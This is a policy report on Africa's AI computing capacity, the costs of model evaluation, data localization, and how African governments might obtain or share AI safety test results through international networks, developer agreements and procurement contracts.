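Africa is often said to have under 1% of the world's data center capacity, counting data centers of every kind. The usual figure is 0.6%, which *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) attributes to a report by the Africa Data Centres Association, an industry body. The industry measures capacity by the electric power available to the computers. *The megawatt and the token* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, forecasts that Africa's capacity will roughly triple to 1.2 gigawatts by 2030, which implies about 400 megawatts now. South Africa has about 70% of the continent's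 digital infrastructure, according to In On Africa's *Governing the digital economy* (2026).

Africa has a larger share of the world's data centers than of their capacity. Forus (2026), a network of civil society organizations, counts 223 facilities in Africa out of more than 11,800 worldwide, or about 1.9% (Forus prints "0.02 percent", apparently by mistake). Africa has 0.6% of the capacity, so its average data center has about a third of the world average capacity.

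Africa's share of accelerators is probably smaller still. An industry analyst quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap* (2026) estimates that Africa has roughly 0.2% of the world's AI computing power.

Published GPU counts differ. The largest confirmed site, which the African technology group Cassava runs in Cape Town, has more than 2,000 GPUs (Bannier, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*, 2026). According to a vendor's blog post, Cassava had 3,000 GPUs operating in South Africa by mid-2026 (Spheron, *GPU Cloud Providers in Africa 2026*, 2026). The lower figure is newer and comes from Cassava itself. For comparison, India's national program alone has deployed 34,381 GPUs (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, 2026).

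Boyd Chislett, a Cassava executive, said on a panel at a Cape Town conference that 40,000 GPUs would need over 100 megawatts, or about 2.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, the Cape Town chips use about 5 megawatts, a little over 1% of Africa's data-center capacity. A country's total data-center megawatts are therefore almost no guide to whether it can run a large model.

Foreign companies control much of Africa's existing computing capacity. *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Hung, Adan and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 African projects worth $12.7 billion, announced between 2019 and 2025. Capital and physical infrastructure accounted for 73% of the funding, but a few global technology firms controlled the computing. Control is similarly concentrated worldwide, with five American companies owning 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers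 control most compute* (2026). Cassava is a partial exception because its founder is the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, but it buys its chips from Nvidia.

### Which announced sites are working

| Site | Status in late 2026 | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Cassava, Cape Town | Running and full | Over 2,000 |
| Vodafone Egypt and Cassava, Egypt | Launched in September | Nvidia chips, number unclear |
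| Stratos Lab and partners, South Africa | Announced in August, no service date | Over 400 planned |
| Cassava, Johannesburg | Proposed | Room for about 8,000, at 2.5 kilowatts each |
| Oracle, Nairobi | Not yet online in mid-November | Unclear |
| Airtel's Nxtra, near Nairobi | Due in July 2027 | Unclear |
| Microsoft and G42, Kenya | Stalled | None |

Cassava has installed far fewer GPUs than it plans to. In 2025 it planned 12,000 across five African sites, and it now hopes to have 40,000 by 2030. According to *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026), it is trying to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for chips, but the talks may not lead to a deal. A Cassava executive told Bannier that the final number of GPUs will depend on what customers need.

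*Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the Egyptian site rents GPUs to government bodies and businesses. Renting could suit an Egyptian regulator, which would not have to buy a machine. The South African project with over 400 chips is harder to assess. Its partners advertise 7.2 exaflops, but Tech.Africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* notes that they do not state the numerical precision, which can greatly change the figure for the same chips.

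The Microsoft and G42 project in Kenya shows that an announced data center can be far from operating. In May 2024, the companies announced plans for a $1 billion data center powered by geothermal energy. Two years later they had not broken ground, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). President William Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity, saying the site would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts.

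Ruto's explanation does not fit the announced budget. Airtel's 44-megawatt data center near Nairobi is expected to cost $150 million, and at that rate $1 billion would build about 290 megawatts, not 1,000. The same money would build much less capacity at an AI site because AI chips are expensive. Stargate, the largest American program, plans to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts, and at that rate $1 billion would build 20 megawatts. Ruto was probably describing a much larger final stage.

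A dispute over money better explains the delay to Microsoft and G42's data center in Kenya. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports that the companies wanted the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of capacity each year, and that talks broke down when it would not guarantee enough. Semafor's sources add that Kenya's treasury never approved the funding. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* reports that the ministry denies the project has failed, but in September Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project.

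Kenya's other large sites are also late or unfinished. Telecompaper's *Airtel Kenya pushes Nxtra data centre launch in Tatu City to July* reports that Airtel's site is delayed, and Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* (2026) describes Oracle's cloud region as moving closer to launch.

### What different evaluations need

The cheapest way to evaluate a model is to send questions to one that someone else runs. Sending the 4,216 prompts from the GSMA and Zindi contest would use about 4.2 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, if each prompt and its answer together took 1,000 tokens. Baker McKenzie puts the average price at about $2.50 per million tokens, down from $10 a year earlier, so the test would cost about $11. It might cost ten times as much on a top model, which is still only about $105.

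Paying people to grade the answers would cost far more. If a Hausa or Swahili speaker spent three minutes on each answer, one pass through the set would take 211 hours, or more than five working weeks.

Running an open-weight model locally takes more equipment. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. A server with eight 141-gigabyte accelerators has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 128 gigabytes for the conversations the model is processing. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the memory needed for the weights, but it changes the model slightly, so the results might not match those from the version the public uses.

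One such server could run the 4,216 prompts in about 70 minutes if it produced 1,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous conversations. Smaller models are much easier to run. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, needs about 27 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single accelerator.

Long agent tests are expensive because an agent usually sends the model the history of its work at every step, so the model processes the same text again and again. An agent that takes 500 steps with an average history of 100,000 tokens uses 50 million tokens, or $125 at the average price. A study of 100 such tasks with ten attempts at each would cost $125,000 for one model. Many suppliers charge less for repeated text, which could reduce the bill considerably.

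Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. A tester might fine-tune an open-weight model to find out how easily someone could remove its safety training. Standard methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer must store corrections and running averages as well as the weights. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 this way would take 432 gigabytes, or four accelerators. A trillion-parameter model would take 16,000 gigabytes, or 15 servers with a total of 120 accelerators, which is about 6% of Cassava's Cape Town site. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less memory.

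The table assumes a rental price of $3 per accelerator per hour.

| Evaluation | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4,216 prompts to a hosted model | 4.2 million tokens | $11 |
| The same prompts to a local trillion-parameter model | One eight-accelerator server for a day | $580 |
| 100 long agent tasks, ten attempts each | 50 billion tokens | $125,000 |
| Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model | Four accelerators for a day | $290 |
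| Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model | 120 accelerators for three days | $26,000 |

Africans may pay more than $3 an hour to rent GPUs. In a Zindi survey reported by ITWeb Brainstorm, only 1% of data scientists had GPUs on their own premises. Another 4% could afford to rent them, but their $1,000 a month bought only two hours a day on older Nvidia A100s, or about $17 an hour. If that rate is for a single chip, a day on an eight-accelerator server would cost $3,200. But a month's $1,000 budget would pay for running the 4,216-prompt test on more than 90 hosted models.

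A lack of computing power therefore does not explain why African regulators have not run simple safety tests. It does limit large agent studies, fine-tuning of the biggest models, and research on model internals, which requires running the weights locally. Agent studies of hosted models run on the developer's machines, so the constraint there is money rather than a shortage of chips in Africa.

Availability may be a bigger problem than price. One server is only 0.4% of the Cape Town site, but the site has no spare capacity. Spheron reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not offer the newer Nvidia chips on a self-service basis in their African regions in July 2026. Spheron rents out GPUs elsewhere and benefits if African supply looks scarce, but Cassava's group also says its AI sites filled up sooner than it expected.

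### Does localization build this capacity?

A comparison of Nigeria and South Africa offers little support for the argument that localization encourages investors to build data centers by guaranteeing them customers. *Path to a Digital Economy* (2026), by the Nigerian law firm Templars, lists requirements to store data locally in Nigeria's cloud policy, telecommunications rules and banking rules, but reports that the country's 11 operating data centers supply only 30 of the 600 megawatts it needs. South Africa has no general requirement to store data locally, and it has most of the continent's data center capacity.

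The comparison does not prove that mandates fail. South Africa has a larger commercial market, and its 2024 cloud policy does require some national security data to stay in the country. Nigeria might have even less capacity without its rules, and its new payment rule takes full effect only in January 2027. Nigeria's rules may also have encouraged some recent investment. Kasi Cloud has $250 million committed to a site in Lagos that is meant to reach 100 megawatts, although its first phase provides only 5.5. Forus describes the project as a sign of private investors' interest and does not attribute it to localization.

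Investment across the continent also does not track how strict each country's rules are. Hung and colleagues found that it clustered in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt. Zambia and Rwanda, which by default require all personal data to be kept in the country, are not among them. Market size probably explains most of this pattern.

The failed talks in Kenya are more direct evidence of what investors want. Kenya already required local copies of health and other strategic data, but Microsoft still asked for guaranteed government purchases. The Next Web explains that local businesses alone would not buy enough capacity to justify the site. The local-copy requirement evidently did not create enough demand, at least for a project of that size.

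Even where a data localization mandate attracts investment, the money is more likely to pay for storage than for accelerators. If a country required hospitals to keep local copies of text records for 10 million patients, at one megabyte per patient, the records would total 10 terabytes and fit on a single ordinary server with no accelerators. The building that houses the server may not suit AI equipment either. According to Baker McKenzie, AI racks draw four to six times as much power as traditional ones.

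Africa lacks affordable GPUs and reliable power more than it lacks buildings. Tsado and Miller warn in *Africa's AI moment* that new data centers may sit empty without them. A rule like Zambia's, which requires data to be processed as well as stored in the country, could increase demand for accelerators. But a hospital that could not find or afford a local model might not use AI at all.

Local computing can also cost more. Nigeria's national grid collapsed twice in January 2026 alone, so data centers there rely on diesel or gas generators. Templars cites an estimate that power accounts for over 35% of the cost of building a Nigerian data center. Operators must also pay for imported equipment in dollars while the naira fluctuates.

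The environmental impact of computing depends on its scale and the country. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs would emit 1,964 tons of carbon dioxide a year in Kenya, where much of the electricity is geothermal, and 412 tons in Sweden. They also note that 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. This shortage is a strong objection to giant AI campuses but not to a testing laboratory, because one eight-GPU server uses about 18 kilowatts, even with inefficient cooling.

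A country that builds its own data centers still depends on foreign suppliers. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, so Zambia or Nigeria could lose access to replacements. Huawei offers Chinese chips for existing African data centers, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, but buying them would replace one foreign supplier with another. To test models, a government could skip the mandate and buy or rent one server. Its eight accelerators would cost $240,000 at an assumed $30,000 each.

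### Computing power from abroad

African teams already use a European supercomputer. Crane AI Labs, a Ugandan company, trained a model that speaks Luganda on Leonardo, a machine in Bologna run by the Italian consortium CINECA. In the partners' press release, *India, Italy and Africa unite to bring voice AI* (Italian Embassy in Nairobi, 2026), the team says, "Cloud credits let you experiment. CINECA lets you build." The partners have an interest in praising the project, and it built models rather than evaluating them. But a machine that can train a speech model can also run safety tests, and the partners plan to publish instructions for later teams.

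The data would have to go to Italy. Data protection law would not require approval for sending invented prompts or downloaded weights there, but it would for patients' voice recordings, because a voice can identify a person even without a name. A Rwandan team would face the same transfer and storage rules as it would for a model hosted in the United States, and European data protection law would probably also apply to the processing.

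Cloud credits, which are free or discounted computing from a cloud company, are easier to start with. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* suggests them, along with donated hardware, because one GPU can cost 75% of Kenya's annual GDP per person. But credits run out, and the company offering them may also sell the model being tested. If the company has no suitable chips in its African region, the work moves to Europe or the United States, which raises the same data transfer problems as in Bologna.

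A shared African facility would reduce the cost for each country but would not remove the need for cross-border transfers. Messages sent from Kigali to a facility in Cape Town would still leave Rwanda. For a regulator bound by a storage rule, having one suitable server in the country matters more than the continent's total capacity. The AfCFTA protocol could eventually make such transfers easier, particularly for companies, because the data would stay among ratifying states.

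Under a sensible division of work, each country would keep real records on its own small machine, where one accelerator can run a 27-billion-parameter model. The shared facility could run invented prompts through the largest open-weight models and lend its engineers to the national teams.

### Dependence on Chinese open-weight models

The best open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon released Ergo as an American alternative in December 2026, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still ahead on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). An African team that wants to inspect the weights of the most capable model it can download will therefore usually study a Chinese one.

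In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so it should not affect weights that anyone can download today. Future open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, which could delay a release or let the government stop it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

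The draft could work against localization because it covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company might therefore need permission to run a restricted model in a Nairobi data center, where patients' messages could stay in Kenya, but not to answer the same messages from servers in China. If it used the servers in China, Kenya's regulator could query the model but not inspect its weights, and the developer would hold the logs.

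Alternatives exist, though they may be less capable. Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* announces that the company will host Nvidia's open Nemotron models in its own data centers. France's Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October. But a team that tested one of these models would learn little about the safety of a Chinese model that local companies had already adopted.

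The cheapest way to keep access to important models is to download them while they are available. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a shared African archive could keep every major downloadable release for very little money. Regulators could then still examine a model after its developer had withdrawn it, which they can't do with a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

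## Agreements on sharing evaluations and African seats in international bodies

An African regulator can download an open-weight model and test it as often as it likes. With a closed model, the developer and the few governments and research groups it gives access to can learn things that no outside test would reveal. Other regulators learn them only if one of these parties agrees to share.

### Four ways to learn what others have found

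| Route | What the state receives | Usual confidentiality | Effect of African data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Prompts, methods and the answers it helps grade | Organizers publish methods but may withhold the models' names | Almost none if the prompts are invented |
| Exchange of results between governments | Another government's findings, perhaps before publication | The recipient must protect security and commercial secrets | Little, unless the results include real people's messages |
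| Agreement with a developer | Whatever the developer offers | The two sides decide | Governs personal data that the state sends |
| Audit terms in a public contract | The documents, logs and tests that the contract names | The contract decides | Governs the logs; may give the buyer a reason to ask for more |

Participants learn a lot about evaluation methods from joint testing, but the published results may be of little use to a buyer. For example, the two models in the exercise on AI agents are unnamed, so a Kenyan hospital can't tell whether it is using the one that failed 80% of the Swahili tasks.

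Sharing evaluation results would be most valuable when another government had tested a model before its release. A report on how well a model helps hackers contains no personal data such as patient records, so African data law would have little bearing on the exchange, much less than the sender's secrecy rules and its promises to the developer. An African recipient would probably have to show that it could keep the results safe, much as a regulator asking for source code would have to under the AfCFTA's source-code annex.

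The other two routes are agreements made directly with the developer. A cooperation agreement usually depends on the developer's goodwill, but under a purchase contract the buyer can withhold payment.

### Kenya in the international network

The main forum for joint testing is the ten-member network that ran the Swahili exercises. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement and were potential members. But *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in September Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed Kenya as the last of the initial members instead. Kenya's ties with Washington may have helped. In April, the two governments had announced a declaration on AI safety, knowledge exchange and digital skills, according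 to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced US-Kenya cooperation agreement on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Upskilling*.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, represented the country at the network's launch in San Francisco in November 2024, as KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports. President William Ruto had created the post only that March, and Thigo still held it in September 2026. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* presents Kenya's strategy as a model for other African countries. This approach worked as diplomacy, since Kenya got a seat in the network and Germany and Italy did not. But an envoy's office negotiates agreements, so another body has to run the tests.

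Kenya still does not appear to have a dedicated AI safety institute. It could join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without one because the network's mission statement (2024) described its members as institutes "and government mandated offices". Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the nine other members had all established institutes. The nearest Kenyan equivalent may be a university center for AI capacity building, which joined a UN-supported training network in July 2026, according to its host university, JKUAT (2026). The center's stated purpose is to build skills, and there is no sign that it evaluates models for the government.

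A permanent institute would have a budget, staff who remember the last exercise, and a secure place to keep confidential results. Without one, Kenya may struggle to do more with its seat than join exercises that other members organize.

The mission statement describes members' plans but imposes no duties on them. Members "plan to work towards" common testing practices, which "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". A member could therefore test a model and withhold the results without breaching the statement. The statement also sets no deadline for sharing, doesn't specify who may see the results, and gives members no right to choose which models the group tests.

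In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", but the change may suit Kenya. Adam Beaumont, interim director of Britain's AI Security Institute, said the institute would focus on helping partners develop practical ways of testing, which a small team needs more than another statement of principles.

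American support is harder to predict. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, says the United States takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Those aims are compatible with Kenya's interest in good Swahili tests but don't include it.

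The network's newest work is mostly advice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, describes a first guide for outside evaluators, which the network's members completed around a meeting in Seoul in July. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep useful logs. Anyone can read it, so Nigeria or Ghana could use it without joining the network.

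Three members published papers alongside the guide, and two are especially relevant to an African regulator. France's institute recommends that a team with little time, computing power or expertise first work out which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone. For a hospital chatbot, the test would also cover the instructions the hospital gives it and the records it can open.

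Agreements to share evaluations are likely to exclude sensitive details. Canada's paper argues for as much openness as possible but would let evaluators withhold test questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks, for example, and successful ways around a model's safety rules. There are good reasons to withhold these, since leaked questions could help attackers and spoil future tests. But a country outside the small group of trusted institutes may then learn that a model is dangerous without learning how to check.

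No other African state has joined. The British institute's account of the July 2026 meeting lists the same ten members as in 2024. Kenya is also working with Australia, Britain and other countries on a separate AI safety declaration, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Kenya's own efforts focus on protecting children, and the article mentions no plan to exchange test results.

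Ethiopia has instead joined a new body based in China. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that it was one of 29 countries to sign the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July. The organization's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair through international cooperation. The article describes no arrangement for testing models or sharing results, and so far nothing public shows that membership has given Ethiopia access to evaluations. If the organization began testing models, an African member might learn something about the Chinese models that many local developers download.

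### Who tests models before release

The most useful results about a new model come from tests done before its public release. The US government has asked companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI for access to unreleased models, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Why Kenyans should care as the US tests AI tools*. Its scientists check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical misuse, and they sometimes test a version with reduced safeguards. Testing that version shows what the model could do if someone got around its protections, which an ordinary customer can't easily find out.

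A few independent groups now have even deeper access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own staff (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

| Evaluator | Access | Who can see the findings |
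|---|---|---|
| US government | Unreleased models, sometimes with reduced safeguards | The US government, and others if it chooses |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | The public; Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Work inside the company within an agreed scope | The public; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
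| Kenya in the joint exercises | Prompts, tasks and model answers | The public, in the joint reports |

No published arrangement gives an African body the results of the American tests or the unredacted findings of the embedded evaluators. African regulators can read the evaluators' public reports, which may be their easiest way to get inside information. But each group of evaluators investigates what it has agreed on with the company. A finding about agents that evade monitoring would matter to African regulators too, but it would not show whether the model gives sound advice on malaria in Hausa.

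An African regulator could try to influence those questions without getting its own access to the company's models. It could give METR or the British institute a set of invented Yoruba prompts and ask it to run them on the next unreleased model. The regulator would not have to hold the developer's secrets, but the evaluator would need the developer's agreement, and the regulator might receive only a summary. No such arrangement is known to exist, but it would require much less of a developer than admitting a new team.

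Even close allies of the United States have no firm right to American evaluation results. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes four nonbinding technology deals that the United States has signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, covering joint research, common standards and AI exports. Kenya's 2024 declaration with the United States mentions support from the American AI safety institute, but it only announces an intention to exchange knowledge and doesn't specify any report that Kenya could request.

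Timothy Ivusah, a Kenyan research analyst interviewed by The Eastleigh Voice, wants his government to start "asking questions and demanding answers", but he also suspects that officials could misuse early access to a company's products to distort competition. Each additional country that sees an unreleased model is another place where a competitor might learn about it, so a developer will want to keep the number small. Kenya would be more likely to succeed if it asked for specific results under a duty of secrecy than if it asked for the model.

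### Rwanda's and Kenya's agreements with Anthropic

Two African governments have signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic that have been published. Rwanda's is a three-year memorandum covering health, education and government services. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes training and technical support for public sector developers, help with plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria, and AI tools for teachers. Digital Watch's *Rwanda and Anthropic sign AI partnership* adds that the developers will get access to Claude and Claude Code, as well as API credits. The memorandum also formalizes an education program that gave educators 2,000 Claude Pro licenses.

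The ministry's summary mentions no evaluation, audit or access to test results. The memorandum may contain other terms, but a government that had won a right to inspect a frontier developer would probably have announced it. Anthropic describes the partnership similarly, emphasizing responsible deployment and "local autonomy".

The agreement could still help Rwanda test the model. Government developers with credits and training could run a few thousand invented questions in Kinyarwanda. However, they would be testing a supplier that also provides their tools and training, and that the health ministry would rely on for its malaria program. A separate regulator or university would be better placed to publish a bad result.

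Kenya's agreement goes further in its wording. The joint declaration that Kenya and Anthropic signed in New York on September 22 lists "AI safety and evaluation" among its areas of cooperation, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). It also recognizes the need to strengthen Africans' capacity to help evaluate and govern advanced AI. Capital FM does not report any requirement that Anthropic share test results, admit Kenyan testers or submit to an audit.

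The declaration is firmer on data. Kenyan law, including its rules on data protection and cybersecurity, will govern any access to government data under future programs, and Kenya keeps its authority over public data. Much of this would have been true anyway, but writing it down makes it harder for a company to argue later that its standard terms or American law should decide what happens to a Kenyan patient's record. The clause does not specify what Anthropic must give Kenya.

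Kenya can fill that gap later, because the declaration lets ministries and agencies negotiate specific programs under it. The health ministry could, for example, make its program conditional on seeing how each new model performed on medical questions in Swahili. However, Diarra (2026), in *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet*, reports that neither this declaration nor another AI agreement that Kenya signed in New York that week comes with funding. A ministry that pays nothing has less bargaining power, although Anthropic presumably values a government partner that other African states watch closely.

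### Audit terms in public contracts

Governments have more influence over AI suppliers when they are buying, because they can set conditions before signing and a supplier that wants the contract has to respond. However, no African public contract that gives the buyer audit rights over a frontier model appears to have been published.

A health ministry buying a chatbot for 300 clinics could ask for:

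- the developer's pre-release results on medical advice, in the clinics' languages where they exist
- notice before the supplier changes the underlying model, with enough time for the ministry to repeat its own tests
- chat logs that the supplier keeps for a fixed period and opens to the regulator
- prompt reports of serious failures, including failures in other countries
- permission to publish the ministry's test results and share them with other African regulators

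The last term places little burden on the supplier and would be easy to overlook. Without it, Zambia might have to pay for a test that Malawi had already run on the same product. A contract can protect the developer's secrets and still let the buyer share scores and examples of dangerous answers.

A local reseller can deliver only what the developer has promised it, so a ministry buying through a reseller would need the developer's written commitment before signing. Several health ministries buying together would be harder for the developer to ignore than one.

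Data law can help by requiring a written agreement. In Rwanda, an organization that wants the authority's approval to send personal data abroad must sign a contract with the recipient. Before approving the transfer, the authority could ask how the recipient will keep logs and report failures. It would find it harder to justify demanding safety tests unrelated to personal data, so the ministry, as the buyer, would have to add those terms. The AfCFTA protocol would not prevent this, since it does not cover government procurement.

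Two governments have taken steps that could lead to audit terms in government AI contracts. Rwanda's national AI policy suggests procurement guidelines to support trustworthy AI, according to Segun and colleagues. Nigeria's data protection authority has signed a memorandum with the Bureau of Public Procurement, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)*. If the two agencies put audit terms into standard contracts, every ministry could use them without hiring its own AI lawyer. The memorandum appears to cover data protection generally, so adding audit terms would take further work.

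Suppliers may also come to see that documentation protects them. Tech Hive Advisory reports that Kenya's High Court suspended an AI-assisted platform for reading medical scans remotely, over alleged breaches of health and data protection rules. A company that had agreed in advance which records to keep would be better able to answer such allegations.

### Proposals for an African institute, forum and task force

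Segun and colleagues propose a single AI safety institute for the continent, building on Kenya's membership in the network. It would test models, study risks in Africa, develop policy and help regulators with specific problems such as election disinformation. It would also represent Africa in global discussions.

Their plan doesn't settle whether the institute should give priority to African or foreign models. They write that it would test "locally developed AI models", but they also want it to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, almost all of which come from abroad. An institute that tested only African models would get access more easily, since it could visit their makers, but it would miss most of what Africans use. A sensible start would be to test foreign models through local products, because the institute could work with the African deployer and still learn how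 the underlying model behaves.

Segun and colleagues also propose a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with all 55 member states and a mandate of at least ten years. It would publish an annual report on incidents and gaps in governance, draft model rules and negotiate collectively with technology companies. The African Union's AI strategy already calls for a yearly conference, and the union has since appointed an advisory group on AI, peace and security. A conference alone would add little to oversight. Collective negotiation is the most valuable part of the proposal, because a developer might answer a request from 55 governments even if it would ignore one from Togo alone.

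In 2025, Joanna Wiaterek, Cecil Abungu and Chinasa Okolo proposed a smaller body, a regional AI safety task force under the African AI Council. It could probably start sooner than an institute because it could borrow experts from universities and governments. But those experts would later return to their jobs, and a developer would hesitate to send confidential results to a temporary group without a secure office. The task force might work best as a first stage, running one or two evaluations to show whether a permanent body would be worth its cost.

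New bodies are appearing before a continental plan is in place. Eswatini has launched a standards center meant to reduce dependence on external assessments, according to Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, reports on a new African council that will advise governments on issues including data ownership, local languages and AI's risks to democracy. Mozambique, Rwanda and Tanzania are setting up AI authorities, according to Tech Hive Advisory. These bodies could one day commission evaluations, but writing standards, advising governments and licensing companies do not by themselves produce test results.

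### The Abidjan Declaration

At their network's 2026 meeting in Abidjan, Africa's data protection authorities adopted a declaration and a roadmap to 2030 that aim to strengthen digital sovereignty through coordinated data governance. They discussed AI, cross-border data transfers and making rules more similar across countries. The network also admitted Malawi, Guinea, Togo and Madagascar, and Nigeria's authority signed memorandums with its counterparts in Morocco and the Gambia.

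Published accounts of the meeting mention no plan to evaluate models. GSMA's *NADPA 2026* (2026) mostly covers mobile money scams, data flows and training for regulators. GSMA, the mobile phone operators' association, took part in the meeting and naturally stresses its own subjects, but regulators also hear about mobile money fraud every day.

The roadmap could still help with testing if it made approvals easier. For instance, if Rwanda's authority accepted Kenya's assessment of a testing laboratory, a clinic in Kigali could skip part of a long application. The authorities could also agree on one form for demanding records from a deployer, so that a supplier in five countries got the same questions in each. Neither step would give the authorities a developer's internal results. A declaration can't override Rwanda's storage rule or Kenya's consent requirement, which only the national governments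 can change.

### One continental body or several national ones

The main arguments for a continental body are that staff are scarce and that countries would otherwise repeat each other's work. By the earlier estimate, a human grader needs 211 hours to go through 4,216 answers carefully once. If ten countries each graded a set of that size separately, the work would take about a year of one person's working time, while a shared center could do it once in little more than five weeks. The center would also build up experience with each new model, whereas a two-person national team might lose half its knowledge when someone resigned.

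A continental body could also survive a hostile government. In Niger, the government approved a decree dissolving the data protection authority and moved its functions to the ministries of justice and the interior, according to Tech Hive Advisory. A government could abolish a national evaluation office in the same way after the office published an unwelcome finding. A continental body would face pressure from its host and its funders, but no single member could abolish it.

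A continental body would have no power over a hospital in Kisumu or a bank in Lagos unless governments granted it that power by treaty. The Malabo Convention took nine years to enter into force, and a treaty that let outsiders demand records could take longer. National regulators already have some of these powers, and they can examine real patients' messages without sending them across a border. A center in Nairobi would need permission to receive Rwandan records and might not get it.

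A developer might trust one secure African laboratory with confidential test results, but not if the laboratory had to pass them to 55 governments, some of which might use them for hacking or surveillance. The laboratory could instead send governments only its conclusions and keep the evidence. A health ministry needs to know that a model fails to recognize heart attack symptoms described in Swahili, but not how to break the model's safety rules. Governments would have to accept conclusions they could not fully check, which would be easier if several of them had staff at the laboratory.

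These considerations favor a small shared laboratory that tests models and negotiates with developers, while national authorities enforce the law and protect real records. The laboratory could start in the East African Community, which has validated an AI strategy for 2026 to 2031 and has several members that share Swahili. It could test models in Swahili for several governments and draw on Kenya's experience in the network. It would do little at first for countries where people mainly use Hausa, Amharic or Portuguese, so it would have to publish its methods for others to adapt.

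### Seats on expert panels

Kenya also helped establish the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. The panel's 40 members, some of them African researchers, serve in a personal capacity, so the African members do not represent a government and have no duty to report to one.

The International AI Safety Report summarizes research on general-purpose AI. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the roughly 30 countries represented on the advisory panel for its first edition in January 2025. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) describes how the report's lead writer, Carina Prunkl, and Kenyan officials discussed the 2026 edition at Daystar University in September, when Kenya was preparing a draft AI policy.

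Africans who advise international bodies can influence which risks a report covers and whose evidence it uses. An adviser who knows the research on Yoruba or Amharic can point out that a claim that a model is safe rests on tests in English. That might lead researchers to develop tests in those languages and funders to pay for them. Advisers also meet the people who run evaluations elsewhere, and a regulator may learn from an informal conversation which results to ask for.

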